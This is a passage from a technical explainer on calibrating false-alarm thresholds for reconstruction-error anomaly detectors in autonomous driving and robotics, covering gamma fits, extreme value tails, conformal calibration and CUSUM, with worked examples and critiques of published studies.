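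### A fitted gamma distribution

A compromise between assuming a bell curve and assuming nothing is to fit a curve that has roughly the right shape. The gamma distribution takes only positive values and has a longer tail on the high side. Its density is

f(x) = βᵅ xᵅ⁻¹ e^(−βx) / Γ(α),

where α sets the shape, the rate β sets the scale, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation √α/β.

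A gamma distribution suits reconstruction error because the error is a sum of squares. If the errors in n coordinates are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, the mean of their squares follows a gamma distribution exactly, with α = n/2. For a window of 16 positions rebuilt from 8 latent numbers, pure tracking noise leaves 24 independent errors, so α = 12.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built this idea into a monitor called SelfOracle. It scores images from a car's front camera, not trajectories, but the steps from error to alarm are the same. They ran the autoencoder on its training images, computed the mean squared error over all pixels of each image, and chose the α and β under which the observed errors were most likely. For any α the best β is α divided by the mean error, and a numerical search finds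 α. The threshold for a target false-alarm rate ε is then

τ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the share of the fitted distribution below x.

In their example, α = 15 and β = 392, so the mean error is 0.0383 and the standard deviation is 0.0099. For ε = 1%, the threshold is 0.065. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put it at 0.0383 + 2.33 × 0.0099 = 0.061, but about 2% of the gamma distribution lies above that, twice the intended rate. The bell curve is less accurate still for a target of 0.1%, where it gives a threshold of 0.069 and 0.47% of the gamma distribution lies above it, nearly five times the intended rate.

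The fitted α of 15 corresponds to about 30 independent errors. An image has thousands of pixels, so α would be in the thousands if their errors were independent. It is presumably much lower because errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated and some views are harder to reconstruct than others. The gamma distribution is therefore a convenient curve that happened to fit well here, and the argument from sums of squares doesn't guarantee that it will fit elsewhere.

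For errors that do follow this distribution, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate on a bell curve | False-alarm rate on the fitted gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ + 2.5σ | 0.063 | 0.62% | 1.4% |
| 99th percentile of the gamma | 0.065 | 0.35% | 1% |
| μ + 3σ | 0.068 | 0.13% | 0.56% |
| Tukey's rule | 0.084 | 0.0001% | 0.017% |
| μ + 5σ | 0.088 | 0.00003% | 0.007% |
| 2μ + 6σ | 0.136 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

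Traffic mixes easy and hard manoeuvres, and a single gamma curve can fit the mixture badly. Suppose 95% of windows show steady driving, with a mean error of 0.04, and 5% show turns, with a mean error of 0.12, and that each group follows a gamma distribution with α = 12. The best single curve has α of about 6.2, and its 99th percentile is 0.095. About three quarters of the turns lie above that threshold, so the detector flags 3.8% of all windows instead of 1%, and nearly all of them are turning vehicles. The true 99th percentile of the mixture is 0.148. A percentile rule would give this value, given enough data, but all the false alarms would still be on turns, which can only be avoided with a threshold that varies with the manoeuvre.

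### How SelfOracle performed

Stocco and colleagues average the last few errors before comparing them with the threshold, so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. If a normal error is 0.04 and a single image scores 0.10, an average over ten images rises only to 0.046, below the threshold of 0.065. If the error jumps to 0.10 and stays there, the average passes the threshold at the fifth image, roughly half a second later at their 10 to 13 images a second.

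Stocco and colleagues tested the monitor in a driving simulator with three tracks. The training data were 124,638 images from ten laps of each track in good conditions. Three neural networks then steered the car on 72 drives, nine in the familiar conditions and 63 with rain, snow, fog, changing daylight or a combination. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road. They divided the recordings into windows of 30 images, about three seconds, and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came in a window that ended 50 images, or more than four seconds, before the failure.

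They compared five ways of rebuilding the image. The sequence network in the last row is recurrent and predicts the current image from earlier ones.

| Network | AUROC (%) | Familiar windows flagged, 5% target (%) | Normal windows flagged in changed conditions, 5% target (%) | Failures caught, 5% target (%) | Familiar windows flagged, 1% target (%) | Failures caught, 1% target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
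| Variational autoencoder | 92.4 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 77.0 | 0.2 | 55.9 |
| Autoencoder, one hidden layer | 90.7 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 72.4 | 0.2 | 59.7 |
| Autoencoder, five layers | 91.1 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 55.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 86.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sequence network | 91.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 0 | 3.5 |

The variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its latent numbers, did best at the 5% target. It caught 405 of 526 upcoming failures (77%) and raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions, so 28% of its alarms were right. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a 1% false-alarm rate in familiar conditions, but the detailed results list it under the 5% target and show that the stricter 1% target caught 56%.

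The sequence network's AUROC was within a point of the best and its AUPRC was the highest, yet at the 5% target it caught a tenth of the failures and never raised an alarm in familiar conditions. Its scores ranked the windows well, but the rule set the threshold too high. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a working alarm. The engineer would have had no warning of the problem, because a false-alarm rate of zero on normal driving looks like a good result.

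Stocco and colleagues seem too generous in taking the rates near 5% as confirmation that the gamma distribution describes the errors. The target applies to single images, but they counted alarms per window, and a window holds 30 images. If the images were independent and unsmoothed, a 5% chance per image would flag 79% of windows. Smoothing lowers the rate, because an average varies less than the single errors to which they fitted the curve. They also left out repeated false alarms that closely followed a first one. The agreement at 5% thus comes from several effects that happened to cancel, and it disappears at the 1% target, where two of the networks flagged 0.2%.

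The rise in the false alarm rate from 4.6% to 11.9% in changed conditions matters more for a real car. Some of these alarms are arguably correct, since the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar conditions, and heavy fog is unfamiliar even when the car gets through it. But a driver who gets an alarm and sees nothing go wrong will still consider it false.

### Later tests of the same threshold

Hussain, Ali and Hong (2021) used the same simulator, three steering networks and gamma threshold in *DeepGuard*. With a 1% target, the detector caught almost nothing. They tried several other targets on simulated drives and settled on 5%, which gave more detections and fewer false alarms. This is a sensible way to choose, but it uses known failures, so the threshold no longer comes from normal driving alone.

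They also tied the car's response to fixed bands of error. Between 0.05 and 0.059, the system lets the car recover by itself or warns the driver. From 0.059 to 0.069 it also slows the car, and above 0.069 it brakes and hands over control. They chose 0.069 because most collisions in their experiments happened above it. These values apply only to that simulator and those networks, since a different camera or image size would change the errors.

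In a harder test, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026) retrained two of SelfOracle's autoencoders on 125,969 images from 630 scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real drives, again with a 5% target. They then tested the autoencoders on 100 moments from other scenes. At each moment, an NVIDIA driving model had planned a path for the next 6.4 seconds, and people had judged nine of these paths unsafe. The autoencoder with one hidden layer flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and 16 of the 91 safe ones. The variational autoencoder flagged none of the unsafe paths and three of the safe ones. On 15 more unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the first autoencoder flagged one and the second flagged two.

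Nine unsafe cases are too few to rank detectors, and the test is not entirely fair to SelfOracle. SelfOracle checks whether the camera image is unfamiliar, but the labels concern the path the car planned, so it can miss a bad plan on an ordinary-looking street. Detectors that score the trajectory itself don't have this mismatch.

The one-layer network falsely flagged 17.6% of the 91 safe cases against a target of 5%, too big a difference to be chance. In the original study, the familiar drives took place on the same three tracks as the training laps, whereas here every scene was new. A threshold fitted to training errors doesn't allow for that difference, so a carmaker that calibrates in one city and sells in another should also expect more false alarms than its target.

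### Peaks over threshold

The bulk of the errors determines most of a fitted curve's shape, but a threshold depends on the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, lets an engineer model the tail separately. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level t approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale s and a shape γ. The tail is heavy if γ is above zero, falls off exponentially if γ is zero, and has an upper limit if γ is below zero.

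The method, called peaks over threshold, starts by setting a provisional level t, often the 98th percentile of the errors. Suppose Nₜ of the n errors exceed t. The chance that a new error exceeds some higher value x is the chance that it exceeds t, about Nₜ/n, times the chance that the excess is greater than x − t:

P(e > x) ≈ (Nₜ/n) × (1 + γ(x − t)/s)^(−1/γ).

Setting this equal to the desired false-alarm rate q and solving for x gives the threshold:

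τ = t + (s/γ) × ((qn/Nₜ)^(−γ) − 1).

For example, suppose 10,000 normal errors have a 98th percentile of 0.060, so that Nₜ = 200, and the fit gives s = 0.005 and γ = 0.1. For a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, qn/Nₜ is 1/200. Raising this to the power −0.1 gives 1.699, so τ = 0.060 + 0.05 × 0.699 = 0.095. A plain percentile at this false-alarm rate would rely on the single largest error.

The drawback is that the threshold is sensitive to γ, which is hard to estimate. With 200 exceedances and a true γ near 0.1, the usual uncertainty is about ±0.16. The thresholds below differ only in γ, with t and s held fixed.

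| Target false-alarm rate | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0635 | 0.0636 | 0.0638 |
| 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.082 |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.115 |

The shape parameter γ hardly matters at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, where an ordinary percentile would work as well, but it matters a great deal at 0.01%. If the engineer sets the threshold at 0.095 for the 0.01% target and γ is really 0.25, the detector raises 3.5 times as many false alarms as intended. Overlapping windows make this worse, because one badly reconstructed manoeuvre can supply dozens of the 200 exceedances, leaving far fewer independent ones to fit.

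Davis and colleagues compared peaks over threshold with a bell curve and with Tukey's rule on 11 series from seven sources, including road sensors in Minnesota and taxi bookings in New York and Bengaluru. Peaks over threshold had a higher F1 than the bell curve on seven series and tied with it on the other four. On one New York series, both methods caught every anomaly, but only a fifth of the bell curve's alarms were correct, while peaks over threshold raised no false alarms.

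Their statistical case is weaker than these results. A standard test rejected the bell curve for all seven sources, but they had defined the error as an absolute difference, which can't be negative and so could hardly have followed a bell curve. They rejected the generalised Pareto tail only if the p-value was below 0.001, and none was. At the more common limit of 0.05, they would also have rejected it for four of the seven sources, including two of the road-sensor sources. In theory, the Pareto tail is expected to fit well only above a high enough level, and the 98th percentile may not be high enough for these data.

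This comparison also used labelled anomalies. Davis and colleagues chose q, between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, so that the method caught every anomaly in the data they used to set it up, and they tuned the bell curve's cut-off for the best F1 on labelled validation data. Their results show that the tail model works well with a well-chosen q, but not how to choose q when the only recordings are of normal driving. In that case, q has to be based on how many false alarms the people in the car can tolerate.

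## What can be guaranteed or checked about false alarms and misses?

Engineers can guarantee a limit on false alarms using only data from normal driving, as long as the car keeps meeting the same kind of traffic as in the calibration data. Any guarantee about misses requires examples of abnormal driving. Engineers also have to test a threshold to learn how it performs in practice.

### Split conformal calibration

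The guarantee on false alarms comes from a percentile rule with a small correction. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain it for robots and other autonomous systems. Its use on trajectories is older. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025), Laxhammar introduced conformal anomaly detection in 2014 with trajectory data in mind. "Split" means that the calibration windows take no part in training. The engineer proceeds as follows:

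1. Train the autoencoder on one part of the normal data and hold back the rest as the calibration set.
2. Compute the reconstruction error of each of the n calibration windows and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and compute the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Set the threshold τ to the kth smallest error and raise an alarm for any new window above it.

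With 199 calibration errors and α = 5%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so nine errors lie above the threshold.

If nothing sets a new normal window apart from the calibration windows, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the n calibration errors. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, which happens with probability (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at most α. In the example it is 10/200, or exactly 5%. This proof doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or gamma distribution, and it holds even for a bad autoencoder.

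A stricter false-alarm target requires more calibration data. If k is larger than n, no calibration error has the required rank, so the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. To avoid this, n must be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 99 errors for a target of 1% and 9,999 for a target of one in 10,000. When n is exactly this minimum, the threshold is the largest error in the set.

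The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an engineer has just one. When the threshold is the largest of 9,999 errors, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds x is (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹⁹. The true rate therefore has a 13% chance of being more than twice the intended rate and a 5% chance of being more than three times it. Lindemann and colleagues give formulas for a stronger guarantee, that the rate stays below α with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. For α = 1%, the simplest formula needs about 15,000 errors to give a finite threshold, and a sharper one needs about 1,700. An exact calculation needs only 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, but the threshold is then the largest of the 299 errors, which makes the detector less sensitive.

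### Calibrating on whole drives

The proof assumes that the calibration errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. Windows from one drive don't meet this condition. Ten thousand windows that start a tenth of a second apart cover under 17 minutes of one car's movement. That is enough windows for the formula at a target of one in 10,000, but they may include no rain, no roundabout and only one driver.

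Recent work on robots avoids the problem by treating a whole run as one observation. The engineer records the highest score in each normal run, sorts these maxima and applies the same rank formula. The chance that a new normal run raises a false alarm at any point is then at most α. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves this for new runs no longer than the calibration runs. The length limit matters because a longer run gives the score more chances to peak. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the maximum a simple but conservative choice.

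Some robot monitors are less conservative because they let the threshold change during the run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at each step to the average score of successful runs at that step plus a calibrated margin. This suits a robot that repeats a task, since it is doing much the same thing at step 50 of every run. Car journeys don't follow a shared sequence like this, so a car would probably need a single threshold.

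Each drive provides only one calibration score, so limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% per drive takes 99 drives. Limiting it to one in 10,000 takes 9,999 drives, which at an hour each is more than a year of continuous driving.

Robot studies often have very few runs. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre. They smoothed each run's scores, took the maximum, and set thresholds on seven normal runs so that 85% of normal runs should pass. They then tested on seven other normal runs and nine failures, and averaged the results over 32 random splits of the normal runs. In the table below, a world model is a network that forecasts what the robot will sense next.

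| Score | Normal runs passed (%) | Failures caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9 | 95.1 |
| Density under a flow model | 86.8 | 91.3 |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3 | 87.5 |
| Distance to nearest normal latent vector | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 80.6 | 45.8 |

Calibration kept the false alarm rate close to its target for all five scores, but the share of failures they caught ranged from under half to nearly all, depending on the quality of the score.

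The pass rates are rough, varying by 17 to 20 points between splits. Ward and colleagues suspect that the few normal runs made some splits unrepresentative. They also describe using the plain 85% quantile. With seven scores, the corrected rank is the seventh, but a plain quantile can fall between the sixth and the seventh. A threshold at the sixth would flag a quarter of normal runs on average. A score made of random numbers, to which the guarantee should also apply, passed only 55% of normal runs.

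Rates per run and rates per step are also easy to confuse. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, calibrated a monitor for robot arms on successful runs and found that α = 5% flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps, while α = 99% flagged only 10% to 15%. They treat this as a mismatch, but their α applies to whole runs, and a single flagged step makes a run a false alarm. A setting that raises an alarm in nearly every run can therefore still leave most steps unflagged. They also used the uncorrected quantile, so they call their level approximate.

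### New cities and seasons

Whole-drive calibration doesn't help if the roads change. A new city's drives aren't exchangeable with the old city's, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Suppose 1% of the windows in the new city show trams, the calibration drives contained none, and every tram scores above the threshold. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would rise to about one in 100. Ward and colleagues also list hardware wear and sensor drift as causes of such shifts, so the guarantee can stop holding even in the original city.

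SelfOracle's false alarms more than doubled when the weather and light changed. Boggia and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in water-quality and payment records, where two of their networks could not follow changes in trend and the resulting errors triggered false alarms under the peaks-over-threshold rule.

Park and colleagues tested detectors on robot tasks that had been absent from training. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of normal runs that raise no alarm, so guessing scores 50%. With one robot controller, a detector based on distance from familiar data fell from 67.0% to 51.3% on the new tasks. On another benchmark, a nearest-neighbour detector rose from 53.5% to 70.4%. It is hard to predict whether a shift will help or hurt a detector, or by how much, so a carmaker has to measure the effect with new normal drives in each place.

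Ward and colleagues recommend adapting or refitting the threshold during long deployments. A threshold that adapts automatically may also adapt to a slowly failing sensor, so someone should check why the reconstruction errors rose before accepting a higher threshold.

### Why normal data cannot limit misses

Some anomalies, such as a steady wrong-way driver when the input is relative to the agent, produce exactly the same errors as normal driving. A detector that flags a share α of normal windows also flags a share α of these anomalies, so its miss rate for them is 1 − α. To guarantee missing at most 5% of every possible kind of anomaly, a detector would therefore have to flag at least 95% of normal windows. Even flagging 95% is not enough if the anomalies have lower errors than normal driving, as a stationary car can.

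Changing the formula for τ can't solve this, because the same normal data are compatible with anomalies that score high and anomalies that score low. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that learning to detect unfamiliar data is impossible under several sets of conditions, though they note that some of these conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that error-free detection is impossible in general when normal and unfamiliar data overlap, and looks for extra assumptions that make learning possible. For traffic, such an assumption might be that every dangerous swerve departs from a smooth path by at least a metre. It has to come from knowledge of bad driving, since normal recordings don't contain that information.

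Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) limited misses in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* by calibrating on unsafe examples. They simulated an aircraft with uncertain handling while the pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A flight was unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the alarm had to come at least a quarter of a second before that. They forecast the aircraft's state and scored the forecast by comparing its distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. They computed this score for 50 unsafe flights and applied the same rank formula, with a tolerable miss rate ε in place of α.

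They repeated this with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested each monitor on 500 flights. The measured miss rate stayed below ε. The formula doesn't limit false alarms, but in their measurements most safe flights raised no alarm. A simpler score, the forecast sideways acceleration, did at least as well as theirs, but it can be used only when someone can define "unsafe" explicitly.

With 50 unsafe trajectories, the formula can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing 0.1% requires 999 unsafe trajectories. The guarantee also applies only to trajectories like those in the simulator, in the same proportions.

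Two thresholds can have similar F1 scores but different rates of misses and false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that recognises events, such as a simulated vehicle reaching its goal, from camera images. It compares the threshold with the best F1 on labelled examples with a conformal threshold, which also needs labels but guarantees a detection rate. The conformal threshold raised the detection rate from 83% to 93% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%. F1 works out at about 0.85 in both cases, although the conformal threshold misses fewer than half as many events.

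### Injecting anomalies of increasing size

Engineers can also measure how large a given disturbance must be before the detector flags it. They add disturbances of different sizes to held-out normal windows, score the results, and plot the share flagged against size.

The straight-line compressor from the earlier worked example shows what such a curve looks like. It gives a swerve with a peak of s metres a score of 0.314s² square metres, or 0.71 for a peak of 1.5 metres. Suppose the normal windows are straight, and their errors come only from changes of speed and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 square metres. A swerve's sideways error then adds to the normal error. The thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% are 0.46 and 0.69 square metres.

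| Peak of the swerve (m) | Flagged at 1% false alarms (%) | Flagged at 0.1% false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 92 | 9.2 |
| 1.4 | 100 | 47 |
| 1.6 | 100 | 100 |

At the stricter setting, the detector misses nearly every one-metre swerve. This result is more useful than an AUROC because an engineer can compare one metre with the room a car has in its lane.

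A flat curve also shows that the detector cannot detect a particular kind of change. If a detector scores only the target's own path, and the engineer shrinks the gap to the car ahead from 20 metres to 5 without changing that path, the flagged share stays at the false-alarm rate.

Ward and colleagues tested a graded change of this kind in a simulated game where an agent pushes a T-shaped block. They halved the block's friction and then set it to zero, with 512 failed runs at each level. The world model's uncertainty was generally higher on these runs than on normal ones. Two levels are too few to show how large the change must be before it is detected.

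Windows disturbed by injection keep the real tracker's noise, an advantage over the simulated test anomalies in the driving benchmarks. But careless editing can leave traces. If the swerve begins with a jump between two frames, the detector may respond to the jump, and the curve will look better than it should. The disturbance has to start and end smoothly, at accelerations a car can manage.

### The rule of three

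To check false alarms, engineers run the finished detector on new normal drives and count its alarms. Even if they count none, the false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If false alarms arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n hours without a false alarm, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per hour.

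Testing for 300 hours without a false alarm supports a claim of less than one false alarm per 100 hours. Claiming less than one per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 such hours, or 300 from each of 100 cars. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises to 4.7/n if one false alarm occurs in n hours of testing, and to 6.3/n if two occur.

The test hours have to be independent, and the threshold has to be fixed beforehand. Three hundred hours on one commuter route in dry weather give little evidence about the false alarm rate in snow. An engineer who raises the threshold after a false alarm has to restart the count, because otherwise the hours without alarms only show that the detector no longer flags the trajectories that caused earlier false alarms.

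The same calculation works for misses. If a detector catches all of 300 independent injected swerves of a given size, its miss rate for swerves like those is below 1% with 95% confidence. Ward and colleagues' cable test had nine failures to detect, so even catching all of them would show only that the miss rate is below about 28%, at the same confidence.

### Thresholds tuned on test labels

Many published results use a threshold that no one could have chosen without labels. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on normal measurements from a research reactor, where badly inserted copper wires spoil some readings. They set the threshold at a percentile of the errors on normal measurements, trying percentiles from the 90th to the 99th and keeping the one with the highest F1 against experts' labels. They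 also used F1 to choose the networks' settings.

With this help, the detectors reached F1 scores between 0.58 and 0.80 at four positions in the reactor, but they still missed between 27% and 50% of the anomalies. The lowest F1 comes from a position where experts had marked 31 of 92 profiles as abnormal. Flagging every profile there would give an F1 of 0.50.

A tuned score is too optimistic for a car on the road for three reasons. The search picks whichever threshold happens to suit the particular anomalies in the test, and with a few dozen of them the result depends heavily on chance. An engineer without labelled data can't run the search at all. The best threshold also depends on the base rate of anomalies, which is usually far higher in a test than in traffic. At a fixed threshold, the earlier example detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.80 when a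 fifth of the windows are anomalous, but only 0.03 when one in a thousand is.

Rolland and colleagues show how much the first two effects can reduce detection performance. They measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four counts of right and wrong decisions and is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Their geometric score reached 0.75 and 0.72 on two collections of robot tasks at the best possible threshold, but 0.68 and 0.64 with thresholds calibrated on successful runs. Their learned forecaster fell from 0.49 to 0.35 on one collection and from 0.63 to 0.57 on the other. The ranking of the competing methods also changed.

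Even the calibrated figures may be too optimistic. They are averages over α from 0.80 to 0.95, settings at which about 80% to 95% of normal runs would raise an alarm at some point. Someone who had not looked at labelled failures would probably have no reason to pick that range. The geometric score did best at α between 0.05 and 0.15, while the forecaster became competitive only from 0.85 upwards, and an engineer with only successful runs could not have known this.

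## How should errors be combined over time and across traffic conditions?

A detector that judges each window alone raises an alarm for one noisy window but misses a long run of moderately high errors, because no single error passes the threshold. Combining errors over time reduces both problems. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is the method with the strongest theoretical support, and in ideal conditions it detects a moderate rise in error within a second. Detection is harder in real traffic, because normal errors also rise at busy junctions and stay high for a while.

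### Averages and runs of flags

Suppose normal errors have a mean of 1 and abnormal errors a mean of 2, both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, and successive errors are independent. The three-sigma threshold is 2.5. Only 16% of abnormal errors exceed it, and normal driving still causes a false alarm about every 740 steps, or every 74 seconds at ten steps a second. To get one false alarm in 100 hours (3.6 million steps), the threshold must rise to 3.5. An anomaly then takes 76 seconds on average to produce an error above the threshold.

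Averaging helps because the average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For the same target of 100 hours, the threshold on an average of ten errors is 1.79, and abnormal driving pushes the average past it after about eight steps. An average of 30 errors has a lower threshold of 1.46 but takes about 14 steps to cross it, because the new errors must outweigh more of the old normal ones. An average of five has a threshold of 2.12, which is above the typical abnormal error. The best length depends on the size of the rise, which is unknown beforehand.

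Another option is to raise an alarm only after several flagged windows in a row. If each window has an independent chance p of being flagged, the average wait for k flags in a row is (p⁻ᵏ − 1)/(1 − p) steps. If windows are flagged when their error exceeds 2.0, p is 2.3% for normal windows and 50% for abnormal ones. Four flags in a row then occur on average once in 106 hours of normal driving, but take an average of 30 steps, or three seconds, to appear in abnormal driving. The rule is slow because one error below 2.0 restarts the count and an error of 2.1 counts the same as an error of 4.

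*Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025), a study of data from Porto's metro, turns an autoencoder's errors into yes-or-no flags and smooths them with a low-pass filter, so that only prolonged anomalies count as failures. If such a filter starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards the newest flag at each step, its output passes one half after seven flags in a row, and one missing flag then lowers it by only a tenth.

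### How CUSUM works

CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence against normal driving. Let f(e) be the probability density of an error e in normal driving and g(e) its density in abnormal driving. At each step the detector computes

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(g(eₜ)/f(eₜ))), with W₀ = 0,

and it raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. The logarithm is positive if the error fits abnormal driving better and negative if it fits normal driving better. The lower limit of zero prevents a long normal drive from building up a large negative sum that an anomaly would first have to cancel.

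In the example, the logarithm works out at 4(e − 1.5), so errors above 1.5 raise the sum and errors below 1.5 lower it.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Added to the sum | −2.0 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| Sum W | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Every error is well below 2.5, but the errors sum to 5.2. Whether that sum should raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms the engineer will accept.

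The usual measure is the mean time to false alarm, which is how long the monitor runs on normal traffic, on average, before it raises an alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) calls the reciprocal the false alarm rate. That rate counts alarms per step, so it differs from the share of normal windows that a detector flags. For independent errors, the mean time to false alarm is at least eᵇ steps. This is because the ratio g/f averages 1 in normal driving, so the product of the ratios since the sum last left zero also averages 1, and the chance that it ever reaches eᵇ is at most e⁻ᵇ. Each return to zero starts a new attempt, so reaching the threshold takes at least eᵇ attempts on average, and each attempt lasts at least one step.

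A threshold of 5, which the sequence above would pass, thus guarantees a mean time to false alarm of only 148 steps, or about 15 seconds. Guaranteeing 100 hours requires a threshold of ln(3,600,000) ≈ 15.1. Abnormal errors add an average of 2 to the sum per step, so the detection delay, the time from the start of the anomaly to the alarm, is about eight steps. The guarantee is conservative because, by a standard approximation, the true mean time to false alarm at a threshold of 15.1 is about 500 hours.

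| Rule | Setting for at least 100 hours between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Single error | Above 3.50 | 76 s |
| Four errors in a row | Each above 2.0 | 3 s |
| Average of 30 errors | Above 1.46 | 1.4 s |
| Average of 10 errors | Above 1.79 | 0.8 s |
| CUSUM | Sum of 15.1 | 0.8 s |

A moving average with a well-chosen window does as well as CUSUM here, but only because the window length suits a rise in error of this size. CUSUM has no window length to choose. Multiplying its guaranteed average time between false alarms by ten also adds only 2.3 to the threshold and about a tenth of a second to the detection delay.

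No rule has the shortest delay for every starting time of an anomaly, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Lorden therefore proposed in 1971 that rules be judged by their worst-case average delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that CUSUM is the best rule by that standard for any required mean time to false alarm. This holds when the errors are independent and the engineer knows both f and g.

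### Choosing the rise to look for

Normal recordings can be used to estimate f but not g. One solution is to choose the smallest rise δ in the mean error worth detecting and accumulate e − μ − δ/2, where μ is the mean error in normal recordings. If f and g are Gaussian with the same variance, this equals the logarithm above up to a constant factor. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) uses the same formula to monitor electricity demand.

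Setting δ, the expected rise in error, too high delays detection much more than setting it too low. If δ is 1 and abnormal errors rise by only 0.5, the sum does not grow on average, and detection takes about 8 seconds instead of 0.8. If they rise by 0.25, it takes about 20 minutes. If δ is 0.5 and errors rise by 1, detection takes about 1 second instead of 0.8.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect with forecast errors. It uses the normal distribution, shifted upwards, in place of g. When the true shift was 2.5, a detector designed for a shift of 1 worked, but detectors designed for shifts of 5 and 10 failed.

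### Delays on forecast errors

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues tested two networks that forecast vehicle trajectories, GRIP++ and FQA, on recordings from ApolloScape (dense city streets), nuScenes (mixed urban traffic) and NGSIM (American motorways). They moved one position in a vehicle's recorded past so that its motion still looked ordinary but the forecast got worse. The average distance between forecast and actual positions rose by 35% to 165%, depending on the network and dataset.

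Every detector was set to the same mean time to false alarm and run for 10,000 trials. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, CUSUM took 3 steps to raise an alarm when it used the exact normal and abnormal distributions, 5 when it approximated the abnormal one with a single Gaussian, and 8 when it approximated each with a single Gaussian. A z-score, which compares each error with a moving average, took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50.

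The 3-step delay isn't achievable on the road, because it requires the exact error distribution of the anomalies in the test. The 8-step version still needs their mean and variance. The delays also don't include the wait for the forecast period to end, which takes 6 steps on ApolloScape and 25 on NGSIM.

The paper shows one run in which the threshold was 7 and the alarm came 14 steps after the change. A threshold of 7 guarantees about 1,100 steps between false alarms, or less than two minutes at ten steps a second. At the same pace, the sum would take about 30 steps to reach a threshold of 15. A firmer estimate is difficult because the paper gives two values for the average growth of the sum after a change, for the same network, dataset and error measure. At a threshold of 15, a growth of 0.20 per step implies a delay of about 75 steps, and a growth of 1.01 implies about 15.

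### Easy and difficult traffic

CUSUM's guarantee assumes that normal errors are independent, but in normal traffic they can stay high through a difficult stretch. If the errors in the worked example average 2 for ten steps while a car crosses a busy junction, the sum grows by about 20 and causes a false alarm.

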